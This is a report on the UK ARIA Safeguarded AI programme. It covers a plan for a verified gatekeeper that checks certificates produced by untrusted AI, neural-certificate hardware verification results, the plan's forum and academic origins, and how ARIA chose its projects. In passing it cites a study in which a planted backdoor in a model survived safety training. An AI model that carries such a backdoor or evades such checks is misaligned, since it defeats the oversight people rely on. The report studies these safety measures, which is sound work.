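Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a buffer that stores up to seven packets of data. The buffer repeatedly fills and empties, and the designer wants proof that it will always fill up again. The network gives each state a score. One step after the buffer has been full, the score is 14. It falls by one at every step until it reaches 1, when the buffer is full again. Because the score has a lower limit, it can't keep falling by one for ever, so the buffer must eventually fill up again.

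To find such a score, the researchers simulate the circuit from random starting states and train the network until the score behaves correctly at every recorded step. They then give the network and the circuit to a conventional solver, which searches for any possible step that breaks the rule. If it finds one, they add that step to the training data and retrain the network. They had to retrain on only four of their 194 tasks.

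The tasks came from ten common hardware designs, each in several sizes, and every tool had up to five hours per task. The comparison included two academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, and an anonymous commercial one.

| Design | Tasks | Neural method | Commercial tool | nuXmv | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten designs | 194 | 180 | 156 | 117 | 57 |
| Gray counter | 33 | 33 | 22 | 24 | 13 |
| Seven-segment display | 30 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
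| Serial transmitter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| VGA display controller | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A second commercial tool solved none of them. The neural method solved as many tasks in under eight minutes each as nuXmv solved in five hours. On the VGA controller, its training got stuck every time, although a differently structured network later solved nine of those ten tasks. On the serial transmitter, the neural method took up to half an hour, while the commercial tool finished every version within a few seconds.

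The detailed timings are less favourable to the neural method than the totals. On the largest version of a thermocouple interface, it took 3 hours and 37 minutes, while the commercial tool took 13 minutes. On the largest version of one delay circuit, it took 2 hours and 25 minutes, while the tool took about 14 minutes. In both cases the network learned its score within about two minutes, and checking the score took nearly all the remaining time. Dalrymple's plan relies on proofs being easy to check once an AI has found them, but checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks.

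The networks were also tiny. The standard version had 13 neurons in its hidden layers and solved 93% of the tasks. A version with 23 neurons solved only 74%, and it was slower on nearly all the tasks it solved. Giacobbe and colleagues hope that specialised solvers will help, but warn that their results may not carry over to other designs.

This is evidence for one part of the plan. An untrusted learning process produced certificates, a separate program checked them, and the combination solved more tasks than mature tools did. But most of the critics' objections didn't arise in this work, so it doesn't answer them. The code for a circuit is already an exact description of its logic, so nobody had to build a world-model. Each specification fitted on one line and required a yes-or-no answer, not a probability of harm. The neural network served as the proof, and the circuit it described contained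 no AI. The checker was a general-purpose solver plus software to translate the circuit, which is much more code to trust than the few hundred lines that Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind.

ARIA can claim only some of the credit. Mirco Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge support "in part" from the Safeguarded AI programme, but their paper appeared three months after ARIA was due to notify the first applicants, so the grant probably paid for at most the last stage of the work. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate, who now lead separate ARIA projects, helped create a tool that produced neural certificates for control systems. HACMS and seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that Ammann cites, inspired the programme but also predate ARIA.

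Giacobbe's own ARIA project is about certificates that deal with probability. They work like the grid's danger score, so they could supply one of the things the hardware experiment lacked.

### Proofs that fit together

If nobody can verify a large system in one piece, engineers will have to verify its parts and combine the proofs. Capucci and Myers (2026) developed a mathematical framework for this in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Both acknowledge ARIA grants and lead projects on the programme's theory list.

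In assume-guarantee reasoning, which is decades old, each part of a system comes with a conditional promise. If its inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs will satisfy a guarantee. For a part that moves from state to state in steps, two statements are enough:

*if the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe*

*if the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee*

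For example, a grid might have two areas, A and B (the numbers here are invented). One proof shows that A will never draw more than 50 megawatts from B, as long as the voltage B supplies stays within limits. Another shows that B will keep the voltage within those limits, as long as A draws no more than 60 megawatts. Each proof establishes at least what the other assumes, so the two fit together.

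Each area relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular. If both areas are in a safe state now, both guarantees hold now, so both assumptions hold and both areas will be in a safe state at the next step.

Verifying each area of a grid separately can greatly reduce the number of states engineers have to check. If ten areas have 1,000 possible states each, the whole grid has 10³⁰ combinations, but engineers who verify the areas separately have to check only 10,000 states, plus the connections between the areas.

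Capucci and Myers extend this kind of reasoning to systems that change randomly or continuously. For continuous systems they use Lyapunov functions, which measure something like energy. A ball in a bowl keeps losing energy until it rests at the bottom, and an engineer who finds a quantity that behaves similarly in a power grid can show that the grid will settle after a disturbance. Capucci and Myers show how Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system combine into a guarantee for the whole, using category theory to treat the different kinds of system in the same way.

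This is the right problem to work on, given how badly size affects narrow uses. The work is theoretical so far, and Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work. Better ways of combining proofs also don't help an engineer who has the wrong model of area B. According to the 2026 survey, compositional methods scale well but still require precise knowledge of how a system behaves, which is often unavailable.

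Other theory from the programme is further from any application. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) acknowledges a Safeguarded AI grant and funding from the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the US Air Force, so ARIA funded only part of this work too. Dalrymple had asked the theory teams to produce one combined definition of the programme's modelling languages, about as long as a dissertation. He intended other teams to build their world-models, specifications and certificates on that definition, so it is a better measure of the theory work than the number of papers.

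### From a circuit to a power grid

Neither the hardware experiment nor the work on Lyapunov functions tests whether experts can write a world-model that others can understand and correct. Tools such as CatColab, the Topos Institute's online program for building formal models collaboratively, are meant to help them do this. For these tools, speed matters less than whether reviewers notice what is missing from a model. A good trial would give engineers a model with an important omission and compare how many spot it with and without the tool.

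Prototypes in areas such as biopharmaceutical manufacturing, supply chains and infrastructure also need a demanding test. A team that writes a usable model of a drug factory has shown that the first step is possible there. To support the 2024 thesis, the team would also have to train a controller, prove a limit on the controller's risk and show that the controller runs the factory better than existing controls.

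Giacobbe and colleagues verified counters, display controllers and similar parts of a chip, which are far from the everyday, economically significant use that Dalrymple wanted in 2024. A grid is vastly larger, but the more important difference is that its certificate would have to cover a learned controller, people's behaviour and the chance of rare faults, none of which appears in the hardware tasks. Because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, nobody has tested whether such a controller could compete economically in the form Dalrymple proposed.

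The quickest commercial use of this research may be in chip design. According to figures that Giacobbe and colleagues cite, the median custom-chip project spends 60% of its time on verification, so a faster tool could be worth a lot of money. Such a tool would also be much easier to build than a gatekeeper, because the designers already have an exact model of the circuit and no one has to define harm.

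## Where did the idea come from?

Dalrymple built the original plan from other people's work. The goal, the outline of the design and some of the theory of uncertainty came from writers on the alignment forums. Nearly everything he needed to produce and check a proof came from university research, some of it older than LessWrong. His contribution was to combine these ideas, and between December 2022 and early 2024 he also changed the plan's purpose.

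### From a forum post to a programme thesis

In his post of 20 December 2022, davidad asked how to build an AI system that would help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. He used "acute risk period" to mean the years in which a badly designed AI could destroy humanity. He called the post an early draft and invited readers to get in touch.

He proposed giving a single system enormous responsibilities. Representatives of everyone with a stake in the outcome would agree on goals, and AI services would help them write a model of the world and a list of what they wanted. A search would then find a policy that a verified algorithm could prove safe. That policy would direct many smaller AIs, each with a narrow task and a short time limit. The coalition in charge might let the system run for decades while researchers looked for a permanent solution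 to alignment.

| Part of the plan | Forum post, December 2022 | Original thesis, 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model | One model, broad enough to get humanity through the dangerous years | A model of whatever matters to one application, such as a grid | Kept, but much smaller |
| Reviewed version control | Two systems, one for the model and one for people's preferences | One system for models and specifications | Kept |
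| Specification | Warning measures that together make human survival very likely | A limit on the risk of harm in one application | Kept, but narrower |
| Proof search | A verified algorithm, which AI can only speed up | AI looks for any valid certificate, and a small program checks it | Kept, with more kinds of proof |
| Bargaining among stakeholders | A solver chooses the policy, and stakeholders decide whether to deploy it | Stakeholders decide on deployment; bargaining methods are a research topic | Kept, in a smaller role |
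| Ending the acute risk period | The purpose of the system | The programme's most distant hope | Kept as an aspiration |
| Top-level policy | One policy directs many smaller AIs | None | Dropped |
| Commercial demonstration | None | A controller in everyday use at a real organisation | Added |
| Run-time checks | None described | A monitor and, in some designs, a backup controller | Added |

The order of work hardly changed. When the thesis came out in February 2024, a LessWrong member saw the continuity, announcing the thesis under the title *Davidad’s Provably Safe AI Architecture* and calling it "Davidad's agenda".

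The task did become smaller. Kolly and Segerie, who based their explanation on conversations with Dalrymple, wrote that the stakeholders would choose a "pivotal process", an intervention large enough to end the danger. Their examples were "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot. By 2024, Dalrymple was proposing to allocate radio channels in 5G networks. He had agreed that the full world-model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The collider cost billions, so ARIA's £59 million could not have paid for the 2022 plan, but it could pay for a trial of the same method on something like a power grid.

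Dalrymple also gave AI more freedom in the search for proofs. In 2022 he relied mainly on branch and bound, in which an AI only makes suggestions to a trusted algorithm. Two years later he listed branch and bound as one of eight kinds of certificate, and an AI could use any of them because the checker would reject a bad argument of any kind.

 

Of the parts Dalrymple kept, formal bargaining was scaled back the most. In 2022 he planned for a solver to calculate what each possible policy was worth to each stakeholder, pick a compromise that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and break ties with random numbers from a public source. In the first version of the thesis, researchers would only "suggest" bargaining methods. He later moved this work from the machine-learning area to TA1 (2024 numbering), where he expected several academic groups to study it in the open.

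In March 2024 he added a note to the old post saying that the draft was largely out of date and that he no longer used "OAA" as a name, but that he still considered Safeguarded AI to be "an open agency architecture". The label fairly describes how the plan divides up the work. It doesn't cover the proofs, the plan's most distinctive part, which the inventor of the term "open agency" had not asked for.

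### What came from the forums

Drexler set out his model in *The Open Agency Model*, a post of February 2023. He thought large tasks should be divided among AI models, much as an organisation building a factory gives the planning, construction and audit to different people. Some models would propose plans, others would criticise and compare them, and others would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Many writers on AI risk had instead imagined one powerful agent that forms its own goals, makes secret plans and acts on them.

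Drexler expected this separation to make alignment failures less damaging, so that developers could get by with imperfect methods. Dalrymple took the division of labour and added a formal specification, a world-model for experts to audit and a proof, none of which are in Drexler's model. Dalrymple must have known about the idea before Drexler's post appeared, since his own came out two months earlier and he was already citing Drexler's arguments about collusion in the comments. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page credits the proposal to both men, "among others".

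Kosoy and Appel's contribution is harder to separate from older mathematics. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) introduced Kosoy as a research associate at MIRI who had spent more than 15 years in software engineering. She and Appel presented their theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor. Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas, and Appel worked out the proofs and wrote the text.

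Kosoy and Appel wanted to fix a weakness in standard Bayesian reasoning, which works best when one of the reasoner's hypotheses is exactly true. An AI is part of the world and much simpler than the whole, so it can't compute any hypothesis that describes the world exactly. But it might still learn that the world has some useful property. They therefore used credal sets (sets of probability distributions) as hypotheses and judged each course of action by its worst case.

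They acknowledged that this much was a form of imprecise probability. Their main addition was a way to learn from evidence without abandoning a good plan. In their example, you see how a fair coin lands and then say "heads" or "tails", but you have no idea which of two sets of rules applies. Under the first, you earn 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the second, you earn 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you earn 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

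Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. This earns at least 0.5 on average under either set of rules, while naming the side that came up might earn only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads, either answer could then earn 1 or 0, so a reasoner who looks only at what can still happen has no reason to stick to the plan. Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this problem by also tracking what the reasoner would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

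Dalrymple's plan depends much more on the old part of this theory than on the new. In a footnote to the 2022 post, he said that by "infra-Bayesian" he mostly meant credal sets, which are older than Kosoy and Appel's work. Forum regulars had already seen sets of this kind in a 2013 result by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two colleagues. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a version that also allows for processes that never finish, and he cited a 2021 conference paper by the computer scientists Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli for it. He noted that Kosoy and Appel had found much the same structure independently, "motivated entirely by AI safety".

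So he could have found the mathematics in the academic literature. The forum added the argument that it mattered for AI. ARIA says Dalrymple had already spent five years on his vision when the programme began, which would mean he started in about 2019, before Kosoy and Appel published theirs.

The work on boundaries belongs more clearly to the community. Critch's *«Boundaries» Sequence* starts with an idea he thought was missing from game theory, then goes on to problems in effective-altruist debates and gaps in approaches to alignment. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he tried to define the boundary of a living thing as an approximate, directed "Markov blanket", a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. For example, if you know the state of a cell's membrane, learning more about the inside tells you nothing more about the cell's surroundings. Critch compared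 his definition with Garrabrant's work on dividing an agent from its environment, and with the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

Dalrymple hoped to define harm in terms of such boundaries, but Critch's definition is hard to apply to things that move unpredictably. If the variables describe small regions of space, a fixed set of them can't easily follow a grasshopper that might jump either way. The thesis cites neither Critch nor Garrabrant, and its example of a specification uses the word "Harmed" and leaves the definition to be filled in. Dalrymple didn't make the idea a condition of the programme, though he may not have given up on it, since forum members were still discussing what he wanted from boundaries a few days after the thesis came out.

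### What came from universities

The gatekeeper's basic principle, that you needn't trust whoever found an answer if you can check it, has a long academic history. Dalrymple credited the concept of a proof certificate to a 2011 survey by McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer of "certifying algorithms", which supply a certificate with each answer. He also cited a 2005 French report on proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program sends a proof that the program is safe and the customer's computer checks the proof before running it. Much of the gatekeeper follows the same design, with an untrusted AI as the supplier.

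Control engineers had extended the principle to physical systems. In 2007, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published a framework for barrier certificates that covered both worst cases and random disturbances. The danger score for an electricity grid, described earlier, is a barrier certificate. By 2023, Žikelić and colleagues were training controllers for systems with random disturbances and certifying that the systems would probably reach a target while avoiding danger.

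Other researchers had worked on keeping a system safe while it learns or operates. In 2018 Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic "shields", which block a learning system's riskier actions. Dalrymple wanted to build a verifier directly into training, but it would have to be sound, fast enough for real-time use and differentiable (so that training could adjust the controller in response to it). He doubted that anyone could meet all three requirements for a realistic world-model, and suggested using existing shields to adjust the rewards instead. The backup controller comes from work on run-time assurance, which Mehmood and colleagues presented at a NASA symposium in 2022.

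Dalrymple wanted one modelling language that could express five families of models, from differential equations to probabilistic programs, which include language models. He turned to category theorists, particularly Myers, whose draft textbook on categorical systems theory treats many kinds of system in a common framework. Their work gave him a research direction but not a finished tool.

The plan as a whole also had academic precedents. In 2016, well before Dalrymple's forum post, the Berkeley computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out a programme for "verified AI". They named modelling the environment and writing a formal specification among its main challenges. The thesis doesn't cite this work, but Seshia co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple a few months later.

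Russell was an acknowledged influence. When someone asked under the 2022 post whether the plan was basically Russell's "provably beneficial AI", davidad answered that the two had a lot in common, but named two differences. He thought a good enough world-model would probably need credal sets, while Russell mostly used ordinary probabilities. He also wanted people to state their preferences in dialogue with an AI, while Russell had proposed that the AI infer them from what people do.

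These precedents suggest that the plan did not come from the forums alone. Its newer elements were using large language models to write the world-model and find the proofs, and aiming to contain AI more capable than any person. Russell and Bengio, both university professors, shared the worry behind that aim.

### The thesis's 58 references

Counting the works Dalrymple cited gives a rough measure of the balance. The table assigns each of the thesis's 58 references to one group by its main subject, except that anything published on a community forum counts as a forum post.

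| Group | References |
|---|---|
| Verification, certificates and control | 24 |
| Category theory and the semantics of programming languages | 14 |
| Machine learning and data | 11 |
| The risks and potential impact of AI | 5 |
| Other subjects (cryptography, code review and economics) | 3 |
| Forum posts | 1 |

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, is the only forum post, and discusses how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Some of the other assignments are debatable. Two works on Petri nets, a type of diagram for processes, could belong in either of the largest groups, for example. Moving them would not change the main result, that about two-thirds of the references are on verification, control, category theory and semantics.

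Counting works by where they were published understates the community's share, because its members also publish elsewhere. But even if all five works on the impact of AI, including an article by Bengio, counted as the community's, the total would be six out of 58, or about 10%.

The community's 10% share of the citations probably understates its contribution to the plan, because people writing for a public research programme have good reason to cite journals over forum posts, and this thesis omits Drexler. The placement of the citations is more informative than the totals. All five works on AI's impact, including the experiment in which safety training failed to remove a planted backdoor, support the opening argument for the programme. The works on verification appear mostly where Dalrymple explains how to build the gatekeeper, and nearly all the category theory is in an appendix of unsolved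 problems.

The plan therefore resembles the community's other plans much more in its reasons than in its methods. If the community is right about the danger but wrong about which techniques will work, the academic parts of this plan improve its chances of working anyway.

### How the forums received it

People on the forums read the plan. The 2022 post has 80 points (a tally of readers' votes) on LessWrong and 22 comments, including several questions and answers that Dalrymple wrote himself. Kolly and Segerie's explanation of April 2023 has 167 points and 40 comments. Both scores include votes cast after ARIA got involved, and a reader may vote for a post because it is clear or interesting without believing that the plan will work.

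The early comments were friendly but doubtful. One reader called the plan far too ambitious and suggested practising on simulated worlds much simpler than ours, for example by testing new systems of government in them. Dalrymple agreed that they should start with simpler worlds. Another reader thought his own plan was quicker, but feared there wasn't enough time even for that, because he expected AI to surpass people within five years.

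Another commenter raised a deeper concern, that plans like this one risk "playing shell games". The commenter argued that any AI able to do something drastic enough to end the danger must have dangerous abilities somewhere, and that a complicated design can make it hard to see which component has them. The commenter didn't think Dalrymple's plan was worse than similar ones in this way. Dalrymple replied that most of the science was already known and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, specifically into the search for a policy, the step he meant to check against a formal model. His reply identifies where the dangerous abilities would be, but it makes the plan's safety depend entirely on that check.

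Kolly and Segerie were sympathetic enough to explain the plan at length, but they called it "crazy", adding that the problem was crazily hard too. They worried about its cost, its timing and the number of components that all had to work. They also thought Dalrymple had replaced the problem of giving AI the right goals with a political negotiation. Somebody would have to decide whether the parties should be countries, religions or generations, how much weight each should have, and who would speak for people not yet born. They pointed out that MuZero, a game-playing program Dalrymple had used as a model for part of the design, couldn't cope with Stratego, a board game in which players hide their pieces from each other. As far as they knew, nobody had run any infra-Bayesian simulation.

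They also saw reasons for hope. People had built the International Space Station, and AI close to human level could do much of the modelling. They expected useful results even if the plan failed, and thought it unusually well suited to academics. They quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, a leading pessimist about alignment, who doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out. But he thought it rare for anyone to have both such hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they did work out.

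Infra-Bayesianism was contentious and obscure. In early 2023 a "mostly critical review" of the theory received 109 points on LessWrong, and someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory, now advise newcomers to start with someone else's introduction. Kolly and Segerie proposed a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" as an early test, but a researcher who had studied the theory under Kosoy later wrote that neither student nor teacher could guess what this meant.

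Very few people went on to work on the plan as a whole. Dalrymple wanted academic experiments in the third quarter of 2023 and projects inside AI companies by the end of the year. His roadmap didn't include a government research agency. It did suggest using AI to scale up the production of formally verified software, which is close to what ARIA chose in 2025. But after ARIA had funded the programme, one of the people who wrote the explanation reviewed progress and found that most of the early projects hadn't been done. He said the lack of prototypes was his main concern.

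The forum posts give the same impression. In May 2023, Deger Turan posted a roadmap for a collaborative prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, which has 31 points and no comments. In December, other members proposed a "practical, incremental pathway" to it in a post that has 23 points. Some of the plan's components attracted more effort. One is infra-Bayesianism, which its nLab entry describes as part of Kosoy's wider research agenda. A LessWrong post had advertised a job for a mathematician to work on that agenda in April 2022.

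The vision thus circulated in the community before ARIA funded it, and several people there thought it deserved a serious try. This does not mean the community had adopted it. Published reactions from 2022 and 2023 mostly mixed interest with disbelief, and anyone who wanted to join a team building the Open Agency Architecture would have had trouble finding one.

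## Who chose the director, the plan and the projects?

ARIA decided to spend £59 million on Dalrymple's plan, although no team had formed around it by 2023. ARIA leaves most of the judging to its programme directors, and Dalrymple was the director in this case, so the decision may not show that an independent judge disagreed with the community's funders. Such a judge would be valuable, because they could back an approach that everyone else had wrongly dismissed.

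ARIA had to decide whom to hire as director, whether to approve his thesis and budget, and which teams to fund. Under its published rules, outside experts had a formal role only in choosing the teams.

### Hiring a director who already had a plan

ARIA hires a director first and approves a programme later. ARIA's chair, Clifford, wrote in his letter for the 2023–24 annual report that the agency would "live or die by the quality of the people it could attract". It recruits directors in groups. The founding group, which included Dalrymple, started in 2023, a second started in April 2025, and a third is due to start in May 2027.

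ARIA noted in an early progress report that some of its founding directors had arrived "with an emerging thesis", though in theory a new director could spend the first months looking for the best idea in a field. It didn't name them, but Dalrymple must be one of the clearest cases. His plan was already on the Alignment Forum, so ARIA had largely chosen it when it hired him.

ARIA did not need a minister's agreement to choose the programme or its projects. According to DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA decides on its own programmes, and people with "relevant technical expertise" allocate the money to projects. Most public bodies need a separate business case for a large new commitment, but ARIA needed only one for its entire first multi-year budget, so it did not have to make a separate case to the Treasury for Safeguarded AI. ARIA must still ask permission for spending that is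 "novel, contentious or repercussive", but DSIT says that funding novel or contentious research does not count as such spending.

The decision therefore fell to people inside ARIA. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) refers to "programme approval at Exec level", which means approval by the chief executive and a few senior colleagues. The board agrees the annual plan, decides how much risk to accept and is supposed to challenge the chief executive. It met four times that year and discussed programmes and budgets among many other things, so it could question a programme but could not examine the mathematics.

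ARIA may do most of its selection when it hires directors rather than when it approves their programmes. For 2025–26, it aimed to open first calls for seven newly approved programmes, and it opened eight. With a target like that, ARIA presumably expects most of the directors it hires to get a programme. The figures don't show how many theses the executives sent back or how much they changed them.

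ARIA has since acknowledged that this stage needs attention, adding "programme selection and challenge" to its three main strategic risks in the same report. It had responded by revising its minimum standards for approval and hiring a chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, to help assess programmes. Rowstron, a computer scientist who spent more than two decades at Microsoft, started in June 2025, over a year after Safeguarded AI was launched, so he did not review its original thesis before the launch.

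### Reviewers without a veto

Outside experts came in when ARIA chose the teams. ARIA (2024) set out the procedure in June 2024, a month before it was due to tell the theory applicants whether they had succeeded:

1. Applicants send a concept paper of up to three pages. The director and at least one outside reviewer assess it, and ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal.
2. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, assess each full proposal. They score it against the criteria in the call and then meet to discuss it.
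3. The director proposes a set of projects and defends it at an internal meeting.
4. The chief executive gives final approval.

Reviewers' scores are advisory. ARIA states that no reviewer can advance or reject a proposal and that an applicant cannot pass or fail the review. Reviewers don't rank proposals against each other, and their overall score for a proposal need not be the average of their marks on each criterion. ARIA wants proposals to "spike", meaning that a proposal can be outstanding in one respect and weak in others.

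Letting a director choose projects suits a search for distinct bets, because the director can pick a long shot that fills a gap even if a panel would have ranked it below a safer project. ARIA tells its directors to judge the portfolio as a whole rather than each project separately.

Reviewers can be useful even without a veto. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a proof technique, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will notice it. But the director has to listen to the warning for it to change the result. He may not if he believes in the technique more strongly than the reviewers do, which is likely when he wrote the call.

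A more serious limit is that reviewers apply the criteria in the call, so they judge whether a project suits the plan and have no formal way to reject the plan itself. An expert who thought that Capucci's proposal was excellent category theory, but that no gatekeeper would ever work, would have been right to give it a high score.

ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules require a director to withdraw from decisions about anyone with whom they have a real or perceived conflict, and another director takes over. ARIA doesn't say whether co-writing a paper counts as a conflict. The question could have come up, because Abate, who leads one theory project and works on another, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple, Ammann, Bengio and 13 others. Co-authorship is common in small fields and is not evidence of favouritism, but some research councils treat recent co-authors as having a conflict.

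ARIA added some safeguards to the contest for the cancelled machine-learning area, in which a single non-profit was to receive £18 million. ARIA's leadership had to approve every outside reviewer, and the director could reject a proposal for poor quality at the first stage only if a technical colleague independently agreed. Outside reviewers could meet the shortlisted teams and attend the final meeting. The director still made the recommendation and the chief executive still approved it. The contest would have tested the director's discretion more than any other.

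### What outsiders can check

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, under which anyone can ask most British public bodies for information they hold. DSIT confirms the exemption in the framework agreement. Such exemptions are rare, and *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), by the civic-technology charity mySociety, lists only a few other explicit ones, including the Queen and MI5.

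The government was reluctant to explain why it wanted one. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), the business department, which then oversaw ARIA, withheld the evidence behind the decision until the Information Commissioner ruled that it had no right to. openDemocracy, the news site that had requested the papers, then published *Revealed* (2022), in which experts said the papers confirmed how weak the government's case was.

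ARIA must publish information about everyone it funds, except where national security is at stake, and answer requests for environmental information. According to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025), peers heard in July 2025 that the agency also makes quarterly disclosures and publishes its answers to all environmental requests. After one such request about its climate-cooling programme, ARIA eventually released copies of the project proposals, and the Information Commissioner accepted in ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) that ARIA probably held nothing more.

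A proposal about string diagrams is not environmental information, so nobody has the same right to see it. A researcher could ask the University of Oxford for it, since British universities are subject to the Act, but a university can refuse to release confidential material. People can also ask DSIT for anything it holds about ARIA. But ARIA doesn't have to give the department information to help it answer, and because Safeguarded AI didn't need its own business case, the department may have no assessment of the programme's merits.

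ARIA has to disclose the winners but has no equivalent duty to disclose the losers, the reviewers' scores or the occasions when a director stepped aside. This makes it harder to judge how independent ARIA's choices were. Suppose one team from the alignment forums won a theory grant. The director was generous to the community if two such teams applied and severe if 40 did, but the list of winners doesn't show how many applied.

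### The people in charge

Before he joined ARIA, Dalrymple was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford group that studied large risks to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and it had close ties to the rationalist community from early on. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI launched the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, that LessWrong later grew out of the blog, and that Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

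James Martin, who endowed an interdisciplinary school at Oxford, paid to set up FHI, and its first major project had European Union funding. Sandberg writes that staff in those years sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Effective altruists supported FHI only later. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totalling about $20.4 million, including $12.3 million for work on global catastrophic risks. The list doesn't show who paid Dalrymple's salary.

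So the man who chose Safeguarded AI's projects had worked at FHI, an institute with strong financial and intellectual ties to the community. He had also worked in a university, and FHI always had contacts beyond the forums. Russell gave the keynote at a conference it hosted in 2013, and DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, now one of ARIA's outside advisers, spoke at another in 2011.

Ammann had a larger role than her first job title suggests. Dalrymple's programme page says that she had helped run the programme "since before it began" and had effectively run it alongside him. When she succeeded him in 2026, ARIA said that she would bring her own network and ideas. It described the change as a handover and did not mention a competition. Promoting the deputy provides continuity for a programme with under two years left, but a deputy is unlikely to doubt the plan she has helped carry out.

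ARIA's *Building for breakthroughs* (2025) reports that Bengio joined as the programme's scientific director. He had more scientific standing than anyone on the forums and had built his career in universities, which makes him independent of the community in one sense. But he had already signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so he joined as a supporter of the approach rather than an outside examiner.

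ARIA's two chief executives had no comparable part in the idea. Ilan Gur, an entrepreneur appointed by the government, ran the agency until 1 February 2026. Under ARIA's rules, he had the final say on the projects chosen in 2024 and 2025. Fisher took over the next day, after a search that attracted hundreds of well-qualified applicants. She is a computer scientist who specialises in cybersecurity and formal methods. Besides HACMS, she created a DARPA programme on probabilistic programming, a subject several of the theory teams work on.

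In March 2026, the affiliations ARIA listed for its board members and advisers included government, finance, technology companies and universities, but no alignment organisation or effective-altruist funder. Most of these people had to rely on someone else's judgement about alignment, and the obvious person to ask was the director they had hired for his knowledge of it.

### Who leads the theory projects

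Dalrymple's programme page lists 25 leads for 22 theory projects, which belong to TA1.1, the theory part of TA1 Scaffolding in the 2024 numbering. In this report, a project counts as the community's if, before the award, a lead had published alignment research on the forums or received money from an effective-altruist funder. It counts as formal methods if the lead's established field is formal verification, the mathematics of programming languages, category theory or control. A lead who meets both conditions counts as the community's.

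| Background of the project's leads | Projects | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment forums or effective-altruist funding | 1 | 5% | Kosoy |
| Formal methods, category theory or control | 20 | 91% | Staton, Abate, Yoshida, Giacobbe, Myers |
| Neither | 1 | 5% | Rosas, who studies complex systems |

Only Kosoy clearly belongs to the first group. The others are harder to classify because leads don't always publicise small grants and ARIA's list doesn't include their earlier funding. David Corfield, a philosopher, is counted in the second group because his project applies category theory to philosophy. But quite a few errors would not change the result. Even if all six projects led from outside universities belonged to the community, its share would be only 27%.

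Kosoy's team also comes from the community's institutions. She leads it from the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a non-profit, and it includes Appel, with whom she developed infra-Bayesianism. They proposed to study learners whose hypotheses describe the world only in part, and to prove "regret bounds" for them. A regret bound is a limit on how much worse a learner does than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Theirs is the only project on the list whose summary mentions AI that might surpass human intelligence.

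Staton's project at Oxford takes a different approach to some of the same problems. He and eight colleagues work on categorical probability, which uses category theory to describe how models with random behaviour fit together. One of their topics is imprecise probability, the older field that includes credal sets, and they want to use it to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple thus funded both a forum team and an academic team to work on uncertainty about probabilities. Either team's theory might become practical even if the other's never does.

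The other two Oxford projects have less in common with anything discussed on the forums. Abate wants to extend methods that use neural networks to find certificates, so that one certificate could cover several models of an AI system or its surroundings. Yoshida works on session types, a way of checking that programs exchanging messages follow an agreed protocol, and wants to extend them to components that behave unpredictably.

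ARIA's project list has no award sizes, but University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives three:

| Oxford project | Award | Share of the planned £3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Staton, categorical probability | £682,000 | 19% |
| Abate, certificates for AI agents | £234,000 | 7% |
| Yoshida, communication protocols | £85,000 | 2% |
| All three | £1,001,000 | 29% |

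If ARIA kept to the £3.5 million it had announced for the call, the other 19 projects, including Kosoy's, received about £130,000 each on average, but ARIA may have spent more. The University of Oxford first reported Staton's award as £480,000 and corrected the figure in January 2025. On these numbers, Staton's project could easily have received more than Kosoy's team, the only one from the forums, but confirming this would require the size of Kosoy's grant.

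By August 2026, ARIA had marked seven of the 22 projects as closed on Dalrymple's programme page, including Kosoy's and Yoshida's. Staton's and Abate's were still active. A closed project may have reached the end of its contract, so the closures don't show that ARIA had rejected infra-Bayesianism. Alex Kavvos's project at Bristol was also active, but its new title had "event structures" instead of the "two-dimensional Kripke semantics" he had first proposed, which suggests that teams could change direction after the award.

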